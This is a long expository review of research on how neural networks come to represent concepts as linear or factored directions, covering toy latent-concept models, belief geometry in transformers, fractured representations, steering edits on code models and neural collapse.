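A context that fixes "female" rules out "king", but a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising the score of "queen" relative to "king" without limit. Jiang and colleagues argue that these growing score differences largely determine the directions of the difference vectors, because matching ordinary odds requires only moderate inner products.

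To isolate the effect, they consider just two contexts, one that fixes "female" and one that fixes "male", with everything else left open. Write v for g(queen) − g(king). The inner product f(female) · v should be large and positive, and f(male) · v should be large and negative. This is a binary classification problem with v as the classifier and the two contexts as its data. The loss is

exp(−f(female) · v) + exp(f(male) · v)

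Many vectors v separate the two contexts. An earlier theorem about gradient descent on losses of this kind implies that v grows without limit and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction maximizes the smaller of f(female) · v and −f(male) · v for a given length of v. It depends only on the two contexts, so woman − man, princess − prince and girl − boy, which must all separate the same two contexts, approach the same direction. Researchers call such a preference for one of many equally good solutions the implicit bias of gradient descent.

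The alignment can take a long time. Suppose f(female) is (1, 0) and f(male) is (−1, 0), and two opposite difference vectors start at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training changes only their first coordinates. When these reach 5, the odds of the right token are about 150 to 1 and the cosine between the vectors is 0.92. When they reach 10, the odds are 22,000 to 1 and the cosine is 0.98, but this takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. In real text, a word is often unlikely without being impossible. If the wrong token should be a thousandth as likely as the right one, the first coordinates stop growing near 6.9 and the cosine stays at 0.96.

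So far the context vectors were fixed. When gradient descent trains them together with the token vectors, it also aligns the two. Take two vectors u and v with the loss exp(−u · v). Each step adds a multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. The sum u + v therefore grows without changing direction, while the difference u − v shrinks, so both vectors turn towards their sum. If they start perpendicular with length 1, and the steps are small, their cosine is 0.98 by the time their inner product reaches 5. As explained earlier, accurate predictions alone would not guarantee this alignment.

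The theorem that combines these two effects assumes a condition that the simulations cannot meet. The two contexts and all the concept's difference vectors must start perpendicular to one another, the contexts must have equal lengths, and the difference vectors must have equal lengths. For m = 3, this would require six perpendicular vectors in three dimensions. Jiang and colleagues note that random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy the condition, and that their simulated vectors align without it.

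A more serious simplification is that the theorem covers only one concept and two contexts at a time. In the full model, g(queen) is part of a gender difference, a royalty difference and an age difference, and must fit all three. The full model also includes contexts that fix every concept, which by themselves would push all eight tokens equally far apart.

Jiang and colleagues use a network of three concepts to illustrate how training contexts affect token representations. In their example, if the contexts concern only royalty and gender, the tokens form four clusters, and queen − king is parallel to princess − prince but not to woman − man. Training on a wider range of contexts makes all the gender differences parallel.

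### How linear the simulated concepts become

In each simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw a random graph of which concepts depend on which, then choose the probability of each concept given its parents at random between 0.3 and 0.7. They sample complete settings of the concepts and hide a random subset of the concepts in each. The network has to predict the complete setting from the visible concepts, which form the context. The vectors have m dimensions unless otherwise stated. They train the network with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples for each step.

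The table gives average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept, taken among tokens, among contexts, and between tokens and contexts.

| Training | Concepts | Tokens | Contexts | Tokens with contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts and tokens | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| All contexts and tokens | 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| All contexts and tokens | 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
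| All contexts and tokens | 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| All contexts and tokens | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Adam optimiser | 3 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Adam optimiser | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| At most 100 patterns of hidden concepts | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| At most 50 patterns of hidden concepts | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| Some tokens and contexts missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
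| Some tokens and contexts missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Independent random vectors would have an average cosine of about 0. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size separately, gives somewhat lower values with three and seven concepts but nearly the same values with four to six.

Missing contexts have little effect on the average cosines. Ten concepts can be hidden in 1,024 patterns, and with only 50 of them, about 5 per cent, all the averages stay near 0.95 or above. Missing tokens matter more, and they are also more realistic, since real vocabularies have gaps. With 12 concepts, the token differences still have an average cosine of 0.90, but the average for contexts drops to 0.55. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger networks may need more training, or that the missing combinations create additional zero probabilities that disturb the alignment.

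Other simulations, with seven and ten concepts, used fewer dimensions than concepts and found only a modest loss of alignment. No reported network had more dimensions than concepts. A network with three concepts and three dimensions cannot hold a joint representation, which needs seven dimensions. The simulations therefore do not show whether gradient descent would produce a factored representation if a joint one also fitted.

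Later theory can be used to estimate the effect of extra dimensions. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, also from 2024, studies gradient descent on the token vectors and finds that training separates contexts according to which tokens can follow them, which supports the emphasis on impossible tokens. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* describes the geometry of well-trained models using a table that records whether each token ever follows each context, with one row per context and one column per token. Concepts appear as the principal components of the centred table.

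The product method we used for the word pairs also works for the three-concept model's 27 × 8 table. Each concept has a pattern with singular value 3. Each interaction of two concepts has singular value √3, or about 1.73, and the interaction of all three has singular value 1. A three-dimensional embedding built from the strongest patterns therefore contains only the three concept patterns, so it is perfectly factored, whatever the probabilities in the generator are.

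Seven dimensions also leave room for all the interactions. If each pattern enters the token vectors in proportion to the square root of its singular value, the average cosine between the four gender differences falls to 0.20. This figure is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, but it suggests that the narrowness of the vectors may account for much of the linearity in the simulations. The calculation is also compatible with the theorem about two contexts, because a table with only the contexts "female" and "male" contains no interactions.

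### Why different concepts end up nearly perpendicular

In the simulations, the directions of different concepts are also nearly perpendicular. To see why, compare a context that fixes only "adult" with one that fixes "royal" and "adult". The odds of "queen" against "king" are the same in both, because both words are royal. Therefore

(f(royal, adult) − f(adult)) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = 0

Adding "royal" to the context moves the context's vector perpendicular to the gender difference between token vectors. If the representation is also linear and matched, the directions for royalty and gender are perpendicular.

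Jiang and colleagues state the theorem for concepts that are unconnected in the graph, but this calculation does not need that condition. Even if royalty and gender are correlated, the relative odds of two tokens that both fit the context do not change when the context becomes more specific. This may explain why the simulated directions are nearly perpendicular regardless of the graph. Jiang and colleagues instead propose that the cosines are small because difference vectors must be long to make impossible tokens very unlikely, while inner products between different concepts often have to stay small.

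### Much weaker alignment in LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 family of language models. For the tokens, they used 27 concepts with existing lists of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender or "album" and "albums" for number. The differences between paired words' unembeddings were noticeably aligned within a concept and nearly perpendicular across concepts, though near-perpendicularity is weak evidence in thousands of dimensions.

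The more specific prediction is that contexts align with tokens. The test used sentences from translated books in four language pairs, with 150 random samples per pair before filtering by length. For French and Spanish, it compared the average difference between the representations of a French sentence and its Spanish translation with the average difference between French and Spanish word vectors. The cosine was relatively high for the matching concept, nearly as high for other language concepts, and low for unrelated concepts. Because the comparison used absolute cosines, it cannot distinguish vectors that point in the same direction from vectors that point in opposite directions.

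Another test used the Winograd Schema, a set of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two. In one pair, a delivery truck zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast" or "so slow". The difference between the two sentence representations had an average cosine of 0.042 with the difference between the vectors of the two changed words, and the highest value was 0.161. For words from other pairs, the average was 0.011 and the highest value was 0.081.

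In the model's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 in size, so 0.042 is more than chance would produce but far from the simulated values of nearly 1. The test does not match the theory closely, because each sentence already contains the changed word, and the sentence's representation is used to predict what follows that word. In the toy model, the context comes before the token it helps to predict.

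When Jiang and colleagues compared the sentence pairs with the 27 token concepts instead, the highest cosines were about 0.3. The pair "too wide" and "too narrow" best matched the concept of small and big, which makes sense. But the highest value, 0.311, linked the pair "woman" and "baby" to the concept of male and female, which is harder to interpret. These are the top three matches from a large number of comparisons, so they show that some alignment exists but not how common it is.

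Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower values to the complexity of natural language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension. They regard the partial alignment as strong support for the theory. The alignment does support the prediction that matching concepts rank above non-matching ones, but the theorems about gradient descent predict cosines that approach 1.

### From lookup tables to networks

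The latent conditional model leaves out the computation that turns words into a context vector. Each of the 27 contexts has its own vector, and before training, "royal adult" is as unrelated to "royal" as to "male". A language model cannot store a vector for every context, because most long contexts occur only once, so it has to compute the vector from the words. An MLP and a transformer do this differently, but the latent conditional model would represent both the same way. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence that linearity doesn't depend on the architecture, but their model cannot test that claim because it doesn't include an architecture.

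For the same reason, the theorems apply only to the final layer, where the softmax acts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* notes that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, for example, probes and steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. The survey lists explaining this pattern as an open problem.

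*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) moves closer to a real network. Each token again stands for a complete setting of m binary concepts, but the context is now a list of tokens similar to the hidden target. If the target is "queen", for instance, the context could be "king", "woman" and "princess", each differing from it in one concept. The generator also mixes in random tokens as noise.

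With a factored embedding, addition would solve this example. If we write each concept as +1 or −1 in the order royal, female and adult, then "king" is (1, −1, 1), "woman" is (−1, 1, 1) and "princess" is (1, 1, −1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1), which is "queen". A lookup table could also solve it by storing which tokens are similar. "Queen" is similar to all three words in the context, while "man", "prince" and "girl" are each similar to only two.

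The network is a one-layer transformer without residual connections or normalisation. Its attention layer gathers information from the context, and the value matrix acts as the memory that links this information to the target. The trained embeddings can have low rank, meaning that they use few dimensions. The study adds the missing computation from tokens to context vector, but its contexts have no word order, and it doesn't compare the transformer with an MLP.

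Whether training leads to perfect alignment is also in dispute. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how the cosine changes during training in a linear network with two binary concepts, shape and colour. The network minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy, and its output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Under symmetry assumptions about the data, the cosine between the two shape differences ends at

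(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the strength of the shape–colour interaction in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape itself, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets.

The final cosine is 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. All patterns are equally strong in one-hot inputs, so νₓ = 1. If the interaction in the targets is a quarter as strong as shape, the final cosine is 1/3. Yang and colleagues also found that the cosine did not rise steadily in a convolutional network trained on images of coloured shapes, and that it levelled off well below 1.

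These results show that gradient descent doesn't always make concepts linear. They don't refute the theorem about impossible tokens, which concerns a different loss and a single concept at a time. In practice, imperfect linearity limits how well a probe transfers. For example, a probe might learn to separate squares from circles using only red examples. If the blue squares and circles have means four standard deviations apart, and the scores follow a bell curve, Yang and colleagues' approximation gives an error rate on blue examples of about 2 per cent when the cosine is 1, and about 25 per cent when it is 1/3.

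Yang and colleagues also show that architecture affects alignment, an effect the lookup tables cannot capture. In their theory, extra linear layers improve alignment, while a nonlinear function weakens it, so the vectors are less aligned after the function than before. They found evidence of this weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

### Words and concepts that do not fit the model

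The model gives each combination of concepts its own token. In real language, different combinations can produce the same text, and some concepts, such as a speaker's intention, may not appear in the text. Liu and colleagues don't assume that each combination has its own token, and they allow concepts with more than two values. But they get one direction per concept only from contexts that leave almost no uncertainty.

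Many concepts also lack suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives the example of truthfulness, since no pair of single tokens differs only in whether a statement is true. Other concepts are not binary. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports experiments in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represented the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot describe.

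The survey also reports that the relation between a subject and an object tends to be linear if the two often occur together in the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, the relation between countries and their capitals was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not. The theorems about gradient descent do not predict this difference because they describe training that continues indefinitely, which gives even rare pairs time to align.

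## Sequences of composite tokens: separate subspaces for separate factors

The latent conditional model stores a vector for every context, so it can't be used to study how a network builds that vector from a sequence of tokens. The transformers of Shai and colleagues have to build their vectors from such sequences. Each of the 432 different composite tokens they read combines the outputs of five hidden processes that run in parallel. The experiment tests whether a transformer tracks the five processes separately or as one large system.

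### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a process that is in one of a few states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to its next state, both with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

Shai and colleagues work through a two-state example, which we can adapt to the coloured shapes. Let a process emit colours. In state A it always emits red, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B it either emits red and stays in B, or emits blue and returns to A, again with equal probability. A blue therefore proves that the process is now in A. After a red, the observer can only calculate how likely each state is:

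| Reds since the last blue | Probability of state A | Probability of state B | Probability that blue comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The chance of blue here depends on how many reds came before, so the latest token alone is not enough to predict the next one. The probabilities of the two hidden states form the predictive vector, which contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future. For a hidden Markov model, this vector is also called a belief, which only means a list of probabilities for the hidden states.

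A vector of two probabilities that add up to 1 lies on a line segment, and a vector of three lies in a triangle. The belief geometry of a process is the arrangement of its predictive vectors for all possible contexts. Work from 2024 had already found this geometry in the residual streams of transformers trained on a single process. With several processes, the network could have either of two geometries.

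### Why separate beliefs can be enough

A second process of the same kind can generate shapes, with circle in place of red and star in place of blue. Each token now stands for a colour and a shape, and the two processes together have four joint states: AA, AB, BA and BB. A joint belief gives a probability for each of the four states and varies in three dimensions. A factored belief needs only two numbers, one for each process.

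After a blue star followed by two red circles, each process is in state B with probability 2/3. The joint probabilities are 4/9 for BB, 2/9 each for AB and BA, and 1/9 for AA. Each is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factored belief loses no information.

They also remain products after the next token. Write u(i) for the probability that the colour process is in state i, and v(j) for the probability that the shape process is in state j. Let C(i, k) be the probability that the colour process emits red and moves from i to k, and S(j, l) the probability that the shape process emits a circle and moves from j to l. After another red circle, the joint probability of states k and l is proportional to

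Σ u(i) v(j) C(i, k) S(j, l) = [Σ u(i) C(i, k)] × [Σ v(j) S(j, l)]

The sum on the left runs over all pairs of old states. It splits into one sum for colour and one for shape, so updating the two beliefs separately gives the same result as updating the joint belief.

This works whenever the starting belief is a product and the effect of every token splits into one update per factor. Shai and colleagues call such factors conditionally independent, because once the observer has seen the token, each hidden state evolves independently of the others. The factors may still influence each other. For example, the shape process could follow different rules after a red token than after a blue one. The token shows the colour, so the observer knows which rules apply.

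The possible product beliefs form a curved surface inside the three-dimensional space of joint beliefs. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on the surface, but the surface curves through all three dimensions, so a network that copied the joint probabilities would use all three. The factored representation flattens the surface into a square, with each point on the surface mapped to a different point in the square.

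The difference is much larger for the five processes in the experiment. Three are copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, Mess3 keeps its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.2. The remaining two processes are copies of Bloch Walk, which has four symbols. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate Bloch Walk. Its predictive vectors still have three entries and vary in two dimensions, like those of Mess3, but they lie within a disc instead of a triangle.

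The two predictions are therefore:

- joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions
- factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

Shai and colleagues' factored world hypothesis is that transformers favour the factored geometry, which gives each factor its own orthogonal subspace, even when a joint representation would allow better predictions.

### What the trained transformers contain

The main experiment trains a four-layer transformer of width 120 on sequences of eight tokens. A linear map from the last layer's output accurately recovers the predictive vectors of all five processes. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in that layer falls from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. A factored representation would need 10 components, and a joint one would need 135.

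A network of width 120 has too few dimensions for 135 components, so this result alone does not show a preference for factored representations. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained wider transformers. At width 480, a joint representation fits easily, but the networks still used only about as many dimensions as the factored geometry predicts. Using sequences of 33 and 101 tokens also made no meaningful difference.

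The softmax makes the low dimension count at the last layer less surprising. If the factors are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The correct log-odds between tokens are therefore also sums of one term per factor, and for these tokens they vary in at most 12 dimensions. Apart from the effect of normalisation, at least 230 of a joint representation's 242 dimensions would have to leave the prediction unchanged. A wider network has room for these dimensions, but using them would not improve its predictions.

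The embedding matrix is better evidence, because the softmax does not constrain it in this way. The trained matrix has only about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed if each token's embedding is a sum of vectors for its parts. Training did not have to produce this structure, since later layers could in principle have extracted the parts from 432 unrelated embeddings. Successive principal components separate the tokens by their symbols from the different processes. The embeddings therefore group the tokens by their hidden parts before any attention or MLP layer acts on them.

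The subspaces are nearly orthogonal. When Shai and colleagues varied one factor at a time, the five factors' subspaces had 14 dimensions in total, while all the data together took up 12. The overlap between factors fell sharply during training, but only for each factor's two strongest directions, which are enough to recover most of that factor's belief geometry.

To test factors that influence each other, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain. The symbol from one process selects which of three or four versions of the next process runs at that step. The hidden states are then correlated across the dataset, although a factored belief still loses no information in any given context. The transformer's representation again converged to about 10 dimensions.

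Recurrent networks, such as Elman's, matched the predicted number of dimensions less closely than transformers did. A plain recurrent network of width 32 had about 95 per cent of its variance in 10 components, but one of width 64 needed about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, already spread its variance more widely at width 32. Still, linear maps recovered all five factors from every network, and even a recurrent network of width 256 was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

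### Noise that makes factoring costly

So far, the factored representation has lost no predictive accuracy. Shai and colleagues make it lose some by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. The input doesn't mark which tokens were replaced, so the best beliefs about the different factors depend on one another, and a factored representation can't capture that dependence.

In the two-process example, suppose that ε is 0.5, each process is equally likely to be in A or B, and the first token is a blue star. This token is four times as likely to be random as genuine. A genuine blue star would mean that both processes are now in A, while a random one would give no information about them. The probability that both are in A is therefore 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.40. Each process on its own is in A with probability 0.60. A factored belief stores only these two values of 0.60, so it puts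 the probability that both are in A at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 instead of 0.40.

At all eight noise levels tested, from ε = 0 to 0.5, the transformer's representation shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When ε was 0.05 or lower, the representation then stayed close to the factored prediction. When ε was 0.1 or higher, it gradually gained dimensions, and the transformer's predictions improved. Even the noisiest runs ended closer to the factored geometry than to the joint one, but the networks in the main experiments are too narrow to hold the joint geometry.

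Shai and colleagues conclude that factoring is an inductive bias, meaning that the network tends to favour factored solutions over others. They describe the factored solution as an attractor that the network finds quickly and leaves only under sustained pressure from the loss.

The same results could come from the order in which gradient descent learns. The linear networks studied by Saxe and colleagues learn strong patterns before weak ones, whatever form the patterns take. Here the separate factors are the strong patterns. In the blue-star example, the token provides 0.040 units of information (in nats, like the loss) about the two processes separately, and the correlation between them adds only 0.014. A learner with no preference for factoring would probably still learn the larger share first.

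In the noise-free experiment, the number of dimensions first dropped below 10 and then rose to the factored prediction, which supports this reading. We would expect this pattern if the network learned the strongest few directions first and added the rest in turn. An attractor at 10 dimensions does not by itself explain the drop below 10.

The two explanations have the same practical consequence when training is short or the correlations are weak, since a network that learns the factors first may never learn the correlations. Their predictions differ for data in which the correlations carry more information than the separate factors. If transformers still factored such data first, that would be evidence of a preference for factoring. The noise test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because random replacement always leaves the correlations weaker than the factors they come from.

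### Interacting processes

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to processes that influence each other in a loop. Each process, called an agent, receives the other's output as its input. If the network's input includes both agents' outputs, the beliefs about the two agents still split into separate parts. Linear probes recovered both parts with an R² of at least 0.992. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the first study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

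Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these subspaces. They replaced the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. If the network relies on this subspace, its prediction should change to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. The replacement closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and this target. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

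Another experiment used two to five agents, each passing its output to the next. Factored beliefs are predicted to take up 8 dimensions per agent, and joint beliefs 9ᴺ − 1 dimensions for N agents, or 59,048 for five. With three or more agents, the number of components needed to hold 95 per cent of the variance was within one of the number needed for factored beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

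Hiding some of the tokens can make the representation larger. In one set of processes, a factored belief of 8 dimensions suffices if the network receives both agents' outputs. If it receives only one agent's outputs, the beliefs about the two agents become entangled, and an ideal predictor needs about 22 dimensions. The trained networks used 16 components on average when they received both agents' outputs and 27 when they received only one agent's. The increase was in the predicted direction, but even with full information the networks used twice as many dimensions as necessary.

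Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two agents in a loop. A dataset can therefore have more than one valid division into parts, and it is an open question which one a transformer will represent. In these experiments, the researchers knew the parts in advance and looked for those.

The factored geometry also depends on training, at least in recurrent networks. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares a fully trained recurrent network with an echo-state network, whose input and output weights are trained but whose internal connections keep their random starting weights. After one observation, the beliefs of both networks looked factored. By the end of a longer inference task, the fully trained network's beliefs still looked factored, but the echo-state network had mixed its latent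 variables together.

### The case for fractured representations

A network could keep its belief about colour in a single subspace and still update that belief with one set of weights after a red circle and an unrelated set after a red star. Measuring the number of dimensions and the angles between subspaces would not reveal this.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that trained networks are often built this way. In their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, "fractured" means a network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, and "entangled" means mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

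Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. To make the second, Kumar and colleagues gave a layered version of the first network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture.

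The two networks produce identical-looking pictures but differ inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and changing a single weight can open or close the skull's mouth without disturbing the rest of the skull. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. To check whether the trained network would look equally orderly along different axes, Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with principal components and with random directions in weight space, and the difference remained.

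The skull task puts little pressure on the network to learn a factored representation, because the network learns one fixed image and can fit the left and right halves separately without increasing the loss. By contrast, in Shai and colleagues' data, the same hidden parts recur in many combinations, and most of the contexts in a long sequence are new. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to conventional training towards a single fixed objective and do not argue that gradient descent must always produce fractured networks.

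Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. This suggests that the model's addition depended on which objects it was counting. Such errors are harder to find in later models, but Kumar and colleagues note that correct answers do not rule out fracture, as the skull example shows.

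Shai and colleagues cite their own results as a reason for optimism about representations. Their embedding matrix is evidence against fracture at the input, because the embeddings of all tokens with the same hidden part share a component. A more direct test is to change one part inside the network and check whether the same change works in other contexts. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that such interventions are needed because two representations can match on all the observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes.

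### Moving a function from one language to another

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. Four of them had also worked on the study of the five processes. Their generator combines one of three functions with one of eight artificial languages for a whole sequence. The function determines the pattern of an underlying string of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One function rarely repeats a symbol, another usually makes every third symbol the sum of the previous two modulo 3, and the third is Mess3. The language determines how each symbol is written, using a token common to all languages 80 per cent of the time and one of its own tokens otherwise. Runs of blank tokens, which carry no information about the function or the language, interrupt the text.

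A fractured network could store each function eight times, once per language. The theory predicts about 200 dimensions for such a representation and about 20 for one that stores each function once.

In each test, the transformer reads 36 tokens followed by four blanks. The researchers then block its access to the 36 tokens, so it has to rely on what it stored at the blanks. They edit this stored information (the keys and values that attention reads from each position) by adding a difference vector. To change the function, they use the average difference between two functions in the seven languages not being tested.

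There are three kinds of test:

- *Transport* replaces one function with another while keeping the language.
- *Installation* adds a function after a text that reveals only the language, or a language after a text that reveals only the function.
- *Composition* adds a function and a language, from two separately computed edits, after a text that reveals neither.

The language passes if the network then predicts tokens of the right language, and the function passes if it continues three short test strings correctly.

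In a transformer whose attention reaches back only seven tokens, all three tests succeeded in nearly every trial, and the composition test had a success rate of 0.99. Edits from other languages worked as well as edits from the same language. At the blanks, then, the network's representation of a function is much the same across languages, not fractured. The tests don't measure how many dimensions the network uses or whether the subspaces are orthogonal.

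A transformer with unrestricted attention predicted the training data almost equally well, but its success rate for composition was 0.09. This low rate is not evidence of fracture, because the network stored almost nothing at the blanks. Even when given the correct text, it passed only 8 per cent of the tests once the researchers blocked access to that text. It had no need to store the information during training because it could always attend to earlier text. The network with limited attention had to pass the information forward before it went out of reach. That network also had eight layers instead of four, so attention was not the only difference between the two.

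Christensen and colleagues ran parallel experiments on language models that write code. They used four simple functions of a number's digits, such as the sum or product, and ten real programming languages. Each prompt described the task and ended with a standard instruction, and the edits changed the models' internal representations at that instruction. An edit counted as successful if the resulting program passed six tests.

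Transport, installation and the composition of function and language generally worked in two Gemma 4 models, in Qwen3.6-27B and in RWKV-7, a recurrent model. Composition became much harder with a third factor, which was whether the program uses recursion or iteration. The edits had no such effect in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

The three transformers are not typical, since they scored highest in a screening of 26 models on writing code after losing access to the description. In Mistral Small 3.2, edits at the closing instruction largely failed. The original tests used the same wording for the tasks that supplied an edit and those that received it. When the wording differed, success rates fell, though most edits still worked. Because nobody controlled what these models were trained on, the tests cannot show that shared functions in the data caused the shared representation,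 as they plausibly did in the toy model.

More complex edits show the limits of this separation. Christensen and colleagues computed edits for modifications such as "square the result" from some functions and applied them to other functions, in a new language and with new wording. The edits produced the right program in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV-7 but in only 48 for the larger Gemma model. Programming style also does not separate cleanly from language. When an edit for iteration computed from Haskell, which has no ordinary loops, was applied while the model was writing Java, the model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell's. If the edit had carried only "iteration", the model would have written a plain loop, as it does when a prompt asks for iteration in Java.

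## One correct label per combination: structure that appears and then fades

Language models clearly represent what contexts have in common. After "Mary broke the", an example from Zhao and colleagues, they favour nouns for rigid, medium-sized, inanimate things. Yet most long contexts occur only once in the training data, each with a single next word, so no two of them share a set of possible next words that could mark them as similar. For data like this, a well-known theory predicts that the network's final vectors reflect only the labels. If each coloured shape has its own label and all labels are equally common, a red circle should end up as far from a red square as from a blue star.

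### Neural collapse

The theory started from experiments on image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 of them on seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The loss can still fall at that point, because a softmax never gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1.

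In this phase, the final-layer vectors of all images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths, and the angles between them also become equal. The unembeddings of the labels line up with the class means, and the network in effect picks the label whose class mean is nearest to the image's vector. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. Accuracy on new images and robustness to adversarial noise also improved during this phase.

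Three equally common labels, car, truck and dog, are enough to show the geometry. Their one-hot vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the mean gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for car and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) for truck. These two vectors have an inner product of −1/3 and each has a squared length of 2/3, so the cosine is −1/2 and the angle between them is 120 degrees. The three class means form an equilateral triangle, so cars are no closer to trucks than to dogs.

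With K labels, every cosine is −1/(K − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For the eight coloured shapes, every angle is about 98 degrees.

The usual theoretical explanation treats each training example's vector as a free variable, as the latent conditional model does for contexts. Nothing in the problem then distinguishes one pair of labels from another, so the best arrangement relates every pair in the same way. Because this assumption leaves out the inputs, the theory cannot describe any effect they have.

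Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the average cosine is not evidence of collapse, because any K vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1). In the two-hot code for the coloured shapes, for example, a red circle has a cosine after centring of 0.2 with the four combinations that share a value with it and −0.6 with the three that share none. These average −1/7, the same as in the collapsed arrangement, so only the spread of the cosines distinguishes this perfectly factored code from a collapsed one.

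### Shared factors first, labels later

In the colour–shape language of Zhao and colleagues, each of the eight labels has 100 contexts. The input vocabulary has 818 tokens: an identification number for each of the 800 contexts and three variants of each of the six values. The transformers have one to eight layers and widths from 4 to 64, and train for 10,000 passes (epochs) over the same 800 contexts.

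The researchers compared the Gram matrix of the final-layer vectors at intervals with the two tables introduced earlier, one for shared factors and one for labels. In the largest network, with eight layers and width 64, the shared-factor pattern was clear at epoch 30. Contexts with the same label were most similar, those that shared only a colour or a shape were less similar, and those that shared neither were least similar. By epoch 10,000 this pattern had weakened, and the matrix was closer to a simple split between same label and different label.

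For some networks, the correlation with shared factors came close to 1 early in training and then declined, while the correlation with labels kept rising. The decline is larger than it may look, because even a fully collapsed network would have a correlation of 0.71 with shared factors, as calculated earlier. When Zhao and colleagues left out all pairs with the same label, the correlation with shared factors still rose early and fell later.

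The largest networks had both the strongest early structure and the most complete shift towards labels. Limited width therefore doesn't explain the early phase, though a narrow network might be expected to show the most shared structure because it lacks the dimensions to keep all eight labels apart. The researchers preferred the Gram matrix to a simpler measure of how tightly the red or the circular contexts cluster, because a narrow network squeezes all its vectors together, which can look like clustering by colour.

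Two further languages test the effect on inputs a little more like text. In the template language, each context is an identification number followed by a simple sentence without its object. The network predicts the object, whose class depends on the classes of both the subject and the verb. Natural language has similar restrictions. After "The cat devoured the", for example, "tuna" is more plausible than "cookie". Ten subject classes and ten verb classes give 100 object classes, and there are 10,000 contexts.

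A few verb classes are common and most are rare, so the labels are unbalanced. Label-based theory therefore predicts an arrangement that depends on label frequencies rather than one with equal angles. Shared factors again dominated at epoch 30 and weakened later, but some similarity between different labels remained at epoch 10,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the imbalance. Wider networks showed both phases more strongly, while depth mattered less.

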